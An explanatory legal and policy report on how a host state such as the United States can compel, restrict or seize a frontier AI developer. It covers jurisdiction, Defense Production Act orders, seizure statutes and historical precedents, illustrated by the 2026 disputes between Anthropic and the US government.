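# How a Host State Can Compel or Take Over a Frontier AI Developer

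## What a host state is and what it can reach

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the AI company Anthropic a letter ordering it to keep its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, away from all foreign nationals unless it obtained a licence. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), this was the only sure way to comply. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

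Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are examples, and most such companies are in the United States. Their managers decide what to train, when to release it, what customers may do with it and how much safety testing to do first, and several of the companies publish commitments on these points. But each company is subject to the laws of the states where it has its legal seat, staff and computers, and those states can order it to supply, disclose, withhold or hand over what it has built. Until 2026, the use of these powers on AI developers was mostly a subject for AI safety circles, classified policy discussions and speculative scenarios, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* That year, the Pentagon and Anthropic publicly fell out over the military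 use of Anthropic's models.

A host state is any state whose law applies to a developer because the company, its staff, its computers or its assets are there. A developer can have several host states.

### Grounds of jurisdiction

Jurisdiction is a state's authority over people and things, and lawyers divide it into three powers. The American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a chapter of a handbook for judges, describes them as the power to make rules for people (to prescribe), to bring them before a court (to adjudicate) and to make them obey (to enforce). A state may prescribe rules well beyond its borders, but for the most part it can enforce them only within its own territory.

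A state needs a legal ground to prescribe rules. Ryngaert writes in *International jurisdiction law* that states in practice follow a scheme that a Harvard research project set out in 1935. It accepts five grounds: territory, the nationality of the person acting, the nationality of the victim, threats to the state's own security, and a few crimes, such as piracy, that concern every state. This scheme is stricter than the Permanent Court of International Justice's 1927 ruling in the *Lotus* case, which held that states have wide discretion unless some rule forbids them. None of the five grounds formally outranks the others, so two states can each have a good claim over the same company and give it conflicting orders.

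For an AI developer, territory and nationality matter most. Under a standard American statement of the law, reprinted in H2O's casebook page *Territorial Principle*, a state may make law for persons, property and conduct within its territory, and for conduct elsewhere that has a substantial effect within that territory. US courts have accepted some very weak links to US territory. In a foreign bribery case, it was enough that emails had passed through a server in the United States, and in a sanctions case, that a payment had gone through an American correspondent bank. Ryngaert finds such links problematic because people abroad can hardly foresee them, but adds that other governments have barely protested. American lawyers would probably try the same reasoning against a foreign developer that rents American servers or takes payment in dollars.

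Companies have a nationality too. The United States sometimes determines it by place of incorporation, sometimes by principal place of business, and sometimes by both. Anthropic is American by any of these tests, since its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share offering, lists Delaware as its place of incorporation and San Francisco as its head office. Opening a laboratory in London would change neither. The American rules on dealings with Cuba, which the Society's handbook cites, bind every corporation organised under US law and every US citizen or resident, "wherever located". An American researcher who joins a foreign lab therefore remains subject to part of American law.

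The June letter concerned foreign nationals among staff and users. Most of them were outside the Commerce Department's power, but the department had power over Anthropic, which could cut off their access.

Control of inputs gives a state practical leverage more than a separate legal ground. A state with a chip maker or cloud provider on its territory can order that supplier to stop serving a developer, even one with no office or employee there. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips (Barnett and Scher, 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*), and few suppliers can provide them. Cloud companies can also pass information to the state. The Cairo Review calls them possible "quasi-regulators", based on press reports that Amazon Web Services alerted US officials to a weakness in Fable 5 before the June order.

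Control over market access gives a state less power over a developer. The European Union requires American technology companies to follow its data protection rules if they do business there, and many follow those rules worldwide. A state where a developer has only customers is not a host state, because it can bar the developer from its market but cannot send an officer to seize a hard drive in California.

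In law, that limit on enforcement is strict. US authorities may not seize property abroad to satisfy an American judgment, and one country's police may not investigate or make arrests in another without its consent. States get around the limit by putting pressure on people and companies in their own territory. Lutnick's letter concerned users anywhere in the world, but the Commerce Department could enforce it from within the United States because the people able to turn off the models worked for an American company.

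### What there is to reach

A developer's model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are its most valuable asset and among the easiest to copy. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, but a trillion weights at two bytes each would take up two terabytes. That fits on one portable drive and can be sent over a ten-gigabit connection in under half an hour, unless the developer limits outgoing traffic to prevent theft. Training code is smaller still. Barnett and Scher treat "algorithmic secrets", the methods behind the training, as a separate thing to protect, and some of that knowledge exists only in employees' heads.

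Transferring model weights copies them, which favours the host state. A developer that sends its weights abroad still has the original at home, where the state can take it. To put the model out of the state's reach, the developer would also have to delete that copy, and the state can forbid both steps if it acts in time. Once the state has made its own copy, a court can order it to return the file but can hardly be sure that no other copy remains.

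Computers are hard to move because a data centre depends on its building, power supply and cooling, and a replacement takes years. Much of the computing power that developers use also belongs to other companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand. A developer with obligations on that scale cannot easily leave its host state.

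Customer data is as easy to copy as model weights, and how much of it a state can demand depends on how much the developer keeps. Safety measures can increase that amount. According to Anthropic's June statement, the company requires customer data from Fable to be kept for 30 days so that it can study attempts to get past the model's safeguards. During that time, anyone with a valid order can also obtain the data.

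Staff can't be copied, and they can leave, though only one at a time and within the limits of visas and family life. This gives developers some protection, because a state that takes only the weights gets the model as it stood that day and still needs the staff to build the next one. The Cairo Review argues that a nationalised Chinese lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing.

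A developer can move its money quickly until someone freezes it. Future revenue is more exposed, since a state can cut it by banning sales or by no longer buying. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, so losing one customer, even a government, would not necessarily be fatal. Fortune (2026) reported that the Department of War (the Pentagon) announced in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models.

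### Regulation, compulsion and capture

Ordinary regulation sets a general rule in advance for every company of a certain kind and lets each decide how to comply. Compulsion is a legal order that requires a developer to do or stop doing something but leaves its ownership and management in place. Capture is a lasting shift of decisions about the developer's work from its management to the state, whether or not the owner changes.

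Regulation and compulsion can be hard to tell apart. In 2023 President Biden required developers of powerful AI models to give the government information that included their safety-test results and details of their large computing clusters. He did so under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The Cairo Review accepts that this was not a seizure, but sees in it the start of a principle that frontier models are national-security assets open to exceptional state scrutiny. Policy may be heading that way, but this requirement fits better under regulation, because it applied to a whole class of companies and left developers in control of their models. It would be compulsion if the government used the same law to demand one named company's test results within days.

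Capture is harder to spot because it doesn't require any single dramatic order. The Cairo Review breaks control over a frontier system down into custody of it, authority to release it, control of access to it and the final say over its use, and treats formal seizure of the company as only the extreme case. A practical test is to ask who decides, in an ordinary week, what the developer trains and whom it serves. By that test the June order was compulsion rather than capture, because it took only one decision away from Anthropic's managers, and only for 18 days. A long series of such orders could add up to capture, and so could a developer's habit of asking permission. Some AI executives reportedly already believe that the government expects early access to new models and consultation before major launches, though the formal arrangement is voluntary. Barnett and Scher describe an extreme version,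 which they call a US National Project, in which the American government races to build advanced AI and to gain unilateral control over its development worldwide.

### A scale of depth

Powers over a developer differ in how much of its managers' judgement they replace. From shallow to deep, the steps are these:

1. First place in the queue. The developer supplies the product it sells to everyone, but serves the state before other customers.
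2. New terms for the same product. The model stays as it is, and the state changes who may use it or for what.
3. A changed product. The developer has to retrain the model, remove safeguards or build something it does not offer.
4. Hidden access. The developer gives the state a way into its systems or its customers' data, and the customers do not know.
5. Control of research. The state decides what the developer may study or publish, and who may work on it.
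6. Ownership. The state acquires the company, or enough of it to choose who runs it.

The June letter belongs on the second step because it restricted who could use the models without changing the models themselves. The Pentagon's February 2026 demand to use Anthropic's technology on the government's terms belongs there too, although it sought wider use. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that the Pentagon backed this demand with threats to invoke the Defense Production Act and to declare the company a supply-chain risk. If a model has learned in training to refuse a task, new contract terms may not be enough, and the dispute moves to the third step.

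A deeper step does not necessarily do a developer more damage. An order on the first step that took up most of a developer's computing power could hurt it more than a modest state shareholding would. The steps also don't have to come in order. The Cairo Review predicts a sequence in the United States, from reporting duties, through conditions on release, to the integration of labs into defence work, with outright nationalisation a serious option only if those fail or a crisis strikes. But this is a political forecast, and a frightened government could skip most of the sequence.

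A government that bought ordinary shares on the stock exchange could own a large part of Anthropic and still have very little control over it. Under the structure in Anthropic's prospectus, one special share held by a company of the co-founders will carry 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust generally has the authority to elect a majority of the board.

### Questions to ask of any power

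Two powers on the same step can affect those subject to them very differently, depending largely on who can issue the order. A legislature acts slowly and in public, a judge will usually require evidence, and a minister may need only to sign the order, as in June.

Powers also differ in what triggers them. Some require a declared emergency or a specific finding of fact, while others require little more than an official's opinion that security is at stake. Anthropic complained that the June letter did not give specific details of the government's concern, and a developer would find it hard to rebut a concern without those details.

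Whether a company can realistically refuse depends on the penalty. Lutnick's letter threatened criminal as well as civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026), which relays a report by Bloomberg. A company with $131 billion on hand can treat many fines as a business cost, but its managers are likely to be less willing to risk a criminal trial.

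The government may keep an order secret by not publishing it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that this is normal for the private letters that tell a company it needs an export licence. Anthropic was still able to announce its letter the same evening. A gag order goes further by making it an offence for the recipient to reveal that the order exists, which is much more serious for outsiders who rely on the developer's word.

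Court review is most useful before the harm occurs. Anthropic received the June letter at 5:21 p.m. and announced that it was cutting off access that day. Courts take longer to act. After the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a district court largely sided with the company in August 2026, a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The case was still unresolved more than half a year after the dispute began.

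Finally, the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, notes that this covers patents and company stock as well as land. The clause does little to limit what the government may take, so disputes tend to be over the price. If an order only forbids a sale, the company keeps its property, and a claim for the lost income is much harder to win.

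## Orders to supply: the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the US government tell a company which customers it must serve first, whereas the June letter barred Anthropic from serving certain customers. Congress passed the act in September 1950 to help the Truman administration supply the Korean War, and later governments have used it for goods as varied as missiles and baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Three of the original seven titles, or parts, are still law. Title III covers loans and purchases, Title VII covers definitions and information-gathering, and Title I contains the power to compel.

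A company that fills an order under Title I gets paid, normally at its usual price. Disputes are therefore more about what the government may order than about compensation.

### The powers in Title I

The core of Title I is one sentence in *Priority in contracts and orders* (50 U.S.C. 4511). It lets the president require a company to perform a contract that he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" before any other work. To secure that priority, he can make anyone he finds capable of the work accept such a contract, so a company cannot avoid the work by refusing to sign. He can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary or appropriate.

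The allocation power goes furthest, because it lets the government direct how a supplier divides its output among customers. During the Korean War, the government used it to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian production (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the US military's highest appeals court, who found that presidents have barely used the power since. Courts have therefore rarely had to interpret the word "conditions". Congress added "services" to the allocation power only in 1991, which matters for AI because developers mostly sell access to a model running on computers they control, and that looks more like a service than a good.

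The president can use these powers for defence orders without a war or declared emergency. The U.S. Code (2021) defines "national defense" in the act to include military and energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. The priority power does not extend to contracts of employment, so the government can order Anthropic to deliver something but cannot use that power to make an engineer stay and build it.

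The act sets a stricter test for controlling "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". The president must first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. He must also find that the government can't meet defence needs any other way without disrupting the civilian market badly enough to cause appreciable hardship. An order to supply the Pentagon with an AI model would not need these findings. An order to drop most commercial customers and free their computing power for the military probably would. The government could argue that the test still doesn't apply, because it mentions only "material" and a hosted model is a service. The company could reply that the act's definition of materials in the U.S. Code includes products, along with technical information and services ancillary to them.

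### Rated orders and how to refuse them

The president has delegated his Title I powers over most industrial goods to the Commerce Secretary, whose department lets other agencies put priority ratings on their own orders. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a rated order must carry a rating, a definite delivery date ("as soon as possible" doesn't count), an authorised signature and a statement that the recipient must follow the rules. Orders rated DO take priority over all unrated work, and orders rated DX take priority over both. The recipient must place rated orders with its own suppliers for whatever it needs, and those suppliers must do the same. If Anthropic needed more computing power to fill a rated order, its cloud providers could receive rated orders too.

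A company normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. In an emergency, the deadline can be as short as six hours. The company may not charge more, or impose different terms, than it would for a comparable unrated order. It also may not refuse a rated order because it has already promised its capacity to customers with unrated orders. If it cannot meet the delivery date, it must offer the earliest date it can meet.

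Section 700.13 of the rules lets a company refuse a rated order, provided it does not discriminate among customers, when:

- the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or payment;
- it does not supply the item or perform the service;
- it makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years;
- the buyer, if it is not the US government, makes the item or performs the service itself;
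- filling the order would break another Commerce Department rule or order under the DPA or related laws.

An AI developer that sells access to a model but never the model weights could invoke the exception for a company's own use to resist an order for the weights. It could do the same for a model that it keeps for internal research.

But all five grounds apply only "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the department, which administers the regulation that sets them, can direct that they don't apply to a particular order. A company would then have to argue that the statute itself doesn't authorise what the government wants. The default rule for allocation orders is stricter. Under the eCFR's *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order*, a company must accept and comply with every such order it receives, subject only to exceptions in the same section.

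Anyone who wilfully disobeys an order to supply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, according to the U.S. Code's *Penalties*. Congress has not changed the fine since 1950. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged more than $10,000 every five seconds.

### Beef, April 2020

Most uses of Title I attract no attention. Defence agencies routinely use the priority power in procurement, including for software and IT services, as Rozenshtein notes. The coronavirus pandemic showed how quickly a president can extend the power to a new industry.

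On 18 March 2020 President Trump found that protective equipment and ventilators met the scarcity test, and gave the Health Secretary control over their distribution. On 28 April he found that meat and poultry also met the test, and told the Agriculture Secretary to take "all appropriate action" to keep plants running in line with federal health guidance. Outbreaks among workers had cut production at some plants, and some states had closed others completely. In the April order, which the U.S. Code reprints, Trump warned that closing one large beef plant could reduce supply by more than 10 million servings in a single day.

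The order gave one cabinet member authority over an entire industry, based on a few paragraphs of reasoning and the president's own finding. It did not name a company or buy any beef. In March 2021 Congress provided $10 billion to use the DPA for medical supplies, so it showed little resistance to the growing use of the Act. A president who wanted to declare computing power scarce and critical would have a precedent for doing it quickly.

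### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. In the contract, the Pentagon agreed to the company's usage restrictions, which forbid customers from using a model for specified purposes.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum directing that, within 180 days, all the department's AI contracts include standard language permitting "any lawful use". Anthropic would not give up two restrictions, which barred the use of its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human control. Rozenshtein writes that the company had held to both since it entered the defence market.

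The Pentagon held that the law should set the limits on military use and that a supplier should not add its own. Anthropic was unwilling to support some lawful uses. Rozenshtein thinks Congress, not the Pentagon or Anthropic, should write the rules for military AI. If Congress had done so, he argues, Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the military, and Hegseth would have had no reason to threaten it.

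On Tuesday 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and warned that he would invoke the DPA unless Amodei accepted the Pentagon's terms by Friday. Hegseth did not publish a draft order, but Rozenshtein infers from press reports that he meant Title I. The Biden administration had used the much milder Title VII to require reports from AI developers. That earlier use makes it harder for a developer to argue that the act doesn't cover AI at all, but it does not settle what the government may demand under Title I.

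### Faster access to Claude

If the Pentagon wanted only priority access to Claude, a rated order would put its requests ahead of other customers'. Anthropic sells Claude through a programming interface that customers' software calls over the internet, and at busy times customers compete for the computers that run the model.

The government would almost certainly win this dispute, because it would be asking for a product Anthropic already sells, on terms Anthropic already offers. The priority power is meant for such requests, and Rozenshtein calls the authority well established.

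Anthropic could still dispute the quantity ordered. The rules forbid using a rated order to get more of an item than needed or to get it too early, so the Pentagon could not reserve computing power just in case. The company could also insist that priority changes only who is served first, so the Pentagon would get Claude before other customers but with the contract's restrictions still in place. A simple priority order would therefore have been of little use to Hegseth in February.

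### Claude without usage restrictions

Rozenshtein thinks the government most likely wanted the same model with the two restrictions removed from the contract. The central question is then whether the model without those restrictions is an existing product on new terms or a new product.

In the government's view, it is the same product, because the weights and capabilities would be identical and Anthropic's engineers would not have to build anything. The government could rely on the priority power, but a company may refuse a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, so the Commerce Department would have to set that right aside. The allocation power looks more promising, because it lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he deems necessary or appropriate. A condition barring the supplier from restricting lawful military use fits that wording well.

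Anthropic would answer that its restrictions are part of the service. The rules allow a company to refuse an order for "a service not performed", and Anthropic does not sell Claude without those restrictions to anyone. It could also deny singling out the Pentagon, since it would be holding the government to terms the government had already signed. Another argument is that the statute lets the government make a company accept a contract "for the purpose of assuring such priority", which suggests that Congress meant the power to protect the government's place in the queue, not to rewrite the supplier's terms.

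Charlie Bullock, who has analysed how the DPA applies to AI, thinks neither side's argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language arguably favours the government, which seems right on the text alone. Anthropic's better hope would be a judge who was reluctant to let the government decide how the military may use AI by invoking a power last used in earnest to ration metals.

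Even if the government won, Claude might still refuse some requests because of its training, and the Pentagon would then have to ask for a different model.

### A retrained Claude

The government would have a much weaker legal case for an order to retrain Claude and remove its safety behaviour, because a retrained model looks like a new product. Such an order would raise the question of whether the government can use the DPA to make a company supply something it does not currently make.

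According to Baker, the Department of Homeland Security and its disaster-relief agency, FEMA, believe it can. The government could also argue that retraining falls under the act's definition of "services", which includes any effort needed to develop a "critical technology item". It has a precedent of sorts from March 2020, when President Trump ordered his officials to compel the car maker General Motors to make ventilators. But the company was already preparing to build them with a ventilator manufacturer and never tested the order in court.

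Baker himself does not think the Act's text lets the government make companies accept contracts for things they don't ordinarily supply. He argues that if Congress had wanted this, it should have said so clearly. The regulation partly supports him because, by default, it lets a company refuse an order for an item it does not supply.

The major questions doctrine would strengthen this argument. US courts applying it are sceptical when the executive claims a power of vast economic or political importance on the basis of vague statutory wording, and they look for clear authorisation from Congress. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. The government would reply that the DPA is openly a law for directing the economy, so Congress did authorise compulsion. That is a good answer when the government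 wants an existing product sooner, but a much weaker one when it orders a developer to redesign an AI model's behaviour. Rozenshtein also compares forced retraining to the FBI's attempts to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, although the FBI relied on a weaker statute.

Anthropic could also object under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people express views they reject. If choosing how a model should respond is an editorial decision, like choosing what to print in a newspaper, an order to remove Claude's objections to mass surveillance would force the company to express values it opposes. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far the principle extends. The government could respond that it was buying a tool for its own staff and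 that nobody would mistake a military system's output for Anthropic's opinion. No court has settled the question, and a judge who could decide the case on the wording of the DPA would have good reason to avoid it.

Retraining also takes skilled people, and because of the exception for employment contracts, an order could bind the company but not stop its researchers from resigning. The government would then depend on those who stayed to retrain the model carefully. It could avoid this problem by demanding the weights and doing the work itself, but that would be closer to seizing an asset than to placing an order.

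### Why a threat can be enough

Hegseth only needed Anthropic to believe that fighting would harm it more than agreeing, whether or not he could win in court. Rozenshtein quotes Baker on the general point: "Sometimes the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage".

A company that received a formal order would probably have to obey it while challenging it in court. Disobedience is a crime, so Bullock expects that Anthropic would comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can sometimes grant within days. If the order concerned only contract terms, the Pentagon could use the model freely during those days, and a later ruling could not undo that use. An order to retrain the model would take longer to carry out, so a judge would have more time to stop it. The threat was therefore most credible as a way to change the contract terms,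 which was probably what the Pentagon had in mind.

A threat also carries less legal risk for the government than an order. An order challenged in court could lead to a ruling that narrows Title I for every future president, whereas a threat leaves the law as vague as before. Meanwhile, the target has to explain the risk to its customers and investors. Anthropic faced added pressure because other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work as well.

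Still, the threat did not make Anthropic drop its two restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk instead of issuing the order. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that the two threats fit together awkwardly, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to the military and the other treated its technology as indispensable. They are easier to reconcile if the Pentagon saw the danger as a supplier's ability to refuse. Even so, Anthropic's lawyers could have used the supply-chain threat to challenge an order, which may be one reason the Pentagon did not carry out both threats.

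### A law with days to run

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times since 1950. Congress let the act lapse from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. Since then it has relied on short extensions. The latest, part of a stopgap funding bill, moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The House approved the bill by 370 votes to 48 (ASA, *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*), and the president signed it on 2 September (Smith, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, 2026).

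As of 25 November, Congress still had to pass either full-year spending bills or another stopgap by the date the DPA expires, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). If it does not renew the DPA by then, the main powers in Title I will lapse, because they are not among the few provisions that survive without renewal. Given the record, a lapse would probably be temporary. But a developer facing an order during that period could argue that the powers behind it had lapsed, which is a much simpler defence than any of the arguments above.

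A bill pending in the House, H.R. 7688, would renew the act for longer, to September 2031. Warren Davidson, a Republican, and four colleagues from both parties introduced it on 25 February, the day after Hegseth's threat, and the House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. By mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

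The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), would delete "or appropriate" from the DPA's main powers, so the president would have to deem an order necessary for national defence. The president would still make that decision, but a court might ask why the Pentagon needed Claude without restrictions when other developers were already selling their models on the Pentagon's terms.

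Another change would let the government control civilian distribution under Title I only during a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. This condition would apply alongside the scarcity finding, and such control would be capped at one year, with a possible extension of 180 days. The Congressional Research Service reads the emergency condition as applying to Title I in general, but the bill adds it only to the subsection on civilian distribution. On that wording, the government could still order a developer to supply the Pentagon without any such emergency.

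Two other amendments would favour the government. The maximum fine would rise from $10,000 to $100,000, which is still trivial for a frontier developer. More importantly, agencies could waive or revise the rules to speed up purchases of "critical technologies". If AI models qualify, an agency could set aside the grounds for refusal in section 700.13, including a company's right to refuse an order for something it does not supply. The bill's amendments to Title I do not address whether the statute itself allows the government to demand a new product, so a developer ordered to retrain its model could still raise Baker's objection.

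## Seizing or nationalising a company

The original Defense Production Act let the president place orders, and its Title II also gave him a general power to requisition property. Congress let Title II lapse on 30 June 1953, according to Levin's testimony to a House subcommittee (*Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, 2025). A president who wanted to take over an AI developer now would have to use narrower statutes, ask Congress for a new law, or act without statutory authority.

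### What a government can take

In a temporary possession, the government runs a business while the owners keep their title and receive something like rent. In a requisition of use, the government takes the right to use one asset, such as a ship or a data centre, and leaves the rest of the business alone. In a forced transfer, the owner signs over particular patents or shares under threat, and the paperwork may look like an ordinary sale. Full nationalisation makes the state the owner of the whole company, usually by statute and with no date set for returning it. Britain's Post Office took over the country's telegraph companies in 1870 and bought the last large private telephone company in 1912. The state kept the network until 1984, according to Broadband Breakfast's *While Most Countries Put Telephones Inside the Post Office*.

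The choice between seizure and nationalisation matters a great deal for a steel maker but less for an AI developer, because the government could return everything it had taken from the developer and still keep a copy of the model weights.

### Three American seizure laws

The broadest surviving power is in the Military Selective Service Act, the conscription law. Its *Utilization of industry* section (50 U.S.C. 3816) applies even without a war or declared emergency. If the president decides that national security calls for prompt delivery of "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces, he can order them from any company whose plant produces them or could readily be converted to do so.

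If the company refuses the order, delivers late or supplies the wrong quality, the president may take "immediate possession of any plant, mine, or other facility" belonging to it. A government agency then runs the facility to produce what the armed forces need, and the government pays a fair rental. Anyone who wilfully refuses to fill the order commits a felony punishable by up to three years in prison and a fine of up to $50,000. The clause has no expiry date, so the president would still have this power if the DPA lapsed on 11 December.

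Before placing an order above $25 million with an AI developer, the president must notify the armed services committees and wait 60 days while Congress is in session, and either house can block the order. The Supreme Court held vetoes by a single house unconstitutional in 1983, so perhaps only the wait still binds him. An order as large as the Pentagon's 2025 contract with Anthropic would trigger the wait, but he might avoid it by placing a smaller one.

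The wording is a bigger problem. A copy of the weights on a drive could count as an article, but the clause does not mention services, such as access to a hosted model. It also lets the president seize only the facilities of the company that received the order. To take a cloud provider's data centre, he would first have to place an order with that provider and be refused.

Title 10 of the code, which governs the armed forces, contains a similar power in section 4882 (section 2538 until 2022). Under the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization*, the president can use it only "in time of war or when war is imminent", but he doesn't have to notify Congress or wait. He may order "necessary products or materials" of a kind that the company usually makes or could make. If the company refuses, he may seize a plant that can manufacture arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies for the armed forces", again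 paying a fair rental.

The section never mentions software, but "products" is broad enough to cover a trained model, and a government lawyer could call the model a necessary supply. Seizure is harder to justify because the section refers throughout to plants and manufacturing. In wartime, a judge might accept that a data centre manufactures a model, but only by stretching the text. An older wartime law in the U.S. Code, which lets the president take all or part of a factory whose owner refuses certain orders for ships or war material, raises the same difficulty.

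The third law, the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications* (47 U.S.C. 606), lets the president close radio stations or put them under a government department once he proclaims a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency. He can do the same with wire communications only if he proclaims a war or threat of war involving the United States. His control of wire communications must end within six months after the war or threat does, and Congress can end it sooner. The president determines the compensation. An owner who rejects the amount receives 75% of it and may sue for the rest.

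Companies sell access to AI models over wires, so a president could probably use this law to cut a developer's data centre off from its customers. The law is a poor basis for taking the model itself, because it covers communication facilities and not the weights stored in them. But a government department with "use or control" of the data centre would have physical access to the machines.

### The telephone takeover of 1918

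The United States has taken over a whole high-technology industry, for one year. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) describes how the government took over the telephone system at the end of the First World War. A congressman introduced the authorising bill on 27 June 1918. There was no emergency, and supporters presented the power as a precaution. President Wilson gave assurances that he would use it only if telegraph workers went on strike. The House passed the bill by 222 votes to 4, and Wilson signed it on 16 July. Six days later he announced that he was taking over the telephone and telegraph lines.

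He put them under the Postmaster General, Albert Burleson, who had wanted permanent public ownership for years. The Post Office had nobody who could run a telephone network, so Burleson told every officer, operator and employee to carry on as before, and in December he handed operations to a board made up entirely of industry executives. AT&T, the dominant company, benefited from the arrangement because its contract with the government guaranteed a dividend of $8 a share and made the government responsible for any losses.

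Burleson raised charges by roughly $50 million, including a 20% rise in long-distance rates. The system still lost money, and the Treasury paid the companies just over $13 million. Regulators in ten states won injunctions against some of the increases. On 2 June 1919, however, the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 for the federal government, because Congress had authorised the takeover under its war power. By then telephone operators had struck in New England and customers were angry about their bills. The government returned the system on 31 July 1919, nearly nine months after the fighting stopped.

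This was a mild form of control, because AT&T's own managers still made most day-to-day decisions, but it permanently changed the industry. Burleson pressed the companies to resume merging, and Janson and Yoo hold him more responsible than AT&T's president for the return of the company's monopoly. A government that held an AI developer for a year could likewise return it with different release rules, customers and safety practices, and the managers might not be able to undo those changes.

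### Youngstown: seizure without a statute

In 1952, while American troops were fighting in Korea, the steelworkers' union called a national strike to begin at 12:01 a.m. on 9 April. President Truman believed a stoppage would endanger the troops, so a few hours before the deadline he ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer made the companies' presidents operating managers for the United States. The companies could keep collecting money and paying dividends unless he directed otherwise, but they sued.

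The Supreme Court ended the seizure on 2 June 1952 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power to give such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions of either of the two statutes that allowed seizures, and called the procedure in one of them, Title II of the DPA, "much too cumbersome". Black also rejected the argument that Truman could order the seizure as commander in chief. He wrote that taking private property to keep a labour dispute from stopping production was a job for lawmakers.

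Lawyers now rely mainly on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the result. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, divided presidential action into three categories:

1. The president acts with the express or implied authorisation of Congress. His power is at its greatest, and anyone who challenges him carries a heavy burden.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president has only his own constitutional powers, in a "zone of twilight" where the outcome may depend more on events than on legal theory.
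3. The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. His power is "at its lowest ebb", and a court can uphold him only if it finds that Congress has no say in the matter.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had already laid down ways for the government to take industrial property, and Truman had used none of them. One was the power, under the conscription-law clause described above, to seize a plant that fails to fill compulsory orders.

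If a president sent officials to take over Anthropic without citing a statute, his lawyers would argue that the seizure fell in the second category. They would say that Congress has never passed a law on who may hold model weights, and that controlling a model that can break into foreign networks is part of defence against the outside world. Jackson was willing to give presidents the widest latitude in that area. Anthropic would reply that Congress has already decided when a president may take plants and communications facilities, and that it deliberately gave up the general power to requisition in 1953. On Jackson's reasoning, a president who ignored those limits would be in the third category.

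Anthropic has the better argument, at least against a lasting takeover. Its argument would be weaker if foreign spies were copying the weights and officials took custody for a day to stop them. Later courts have also applied the categories less strictly. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court treated them as points on a spectrum and upheld a president's handling of claims against Iran, partly because Congress had long tolerated presidents settling claims of this kind.

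A *Youngstown* dispute can arise without a physical seizure. According to the law firm Jones Walker, a DPA order that made a company change its model's safeguards would raise one. If the act doesn't authorise that order, the president is relying on his own constitutional powers, as Truman was.

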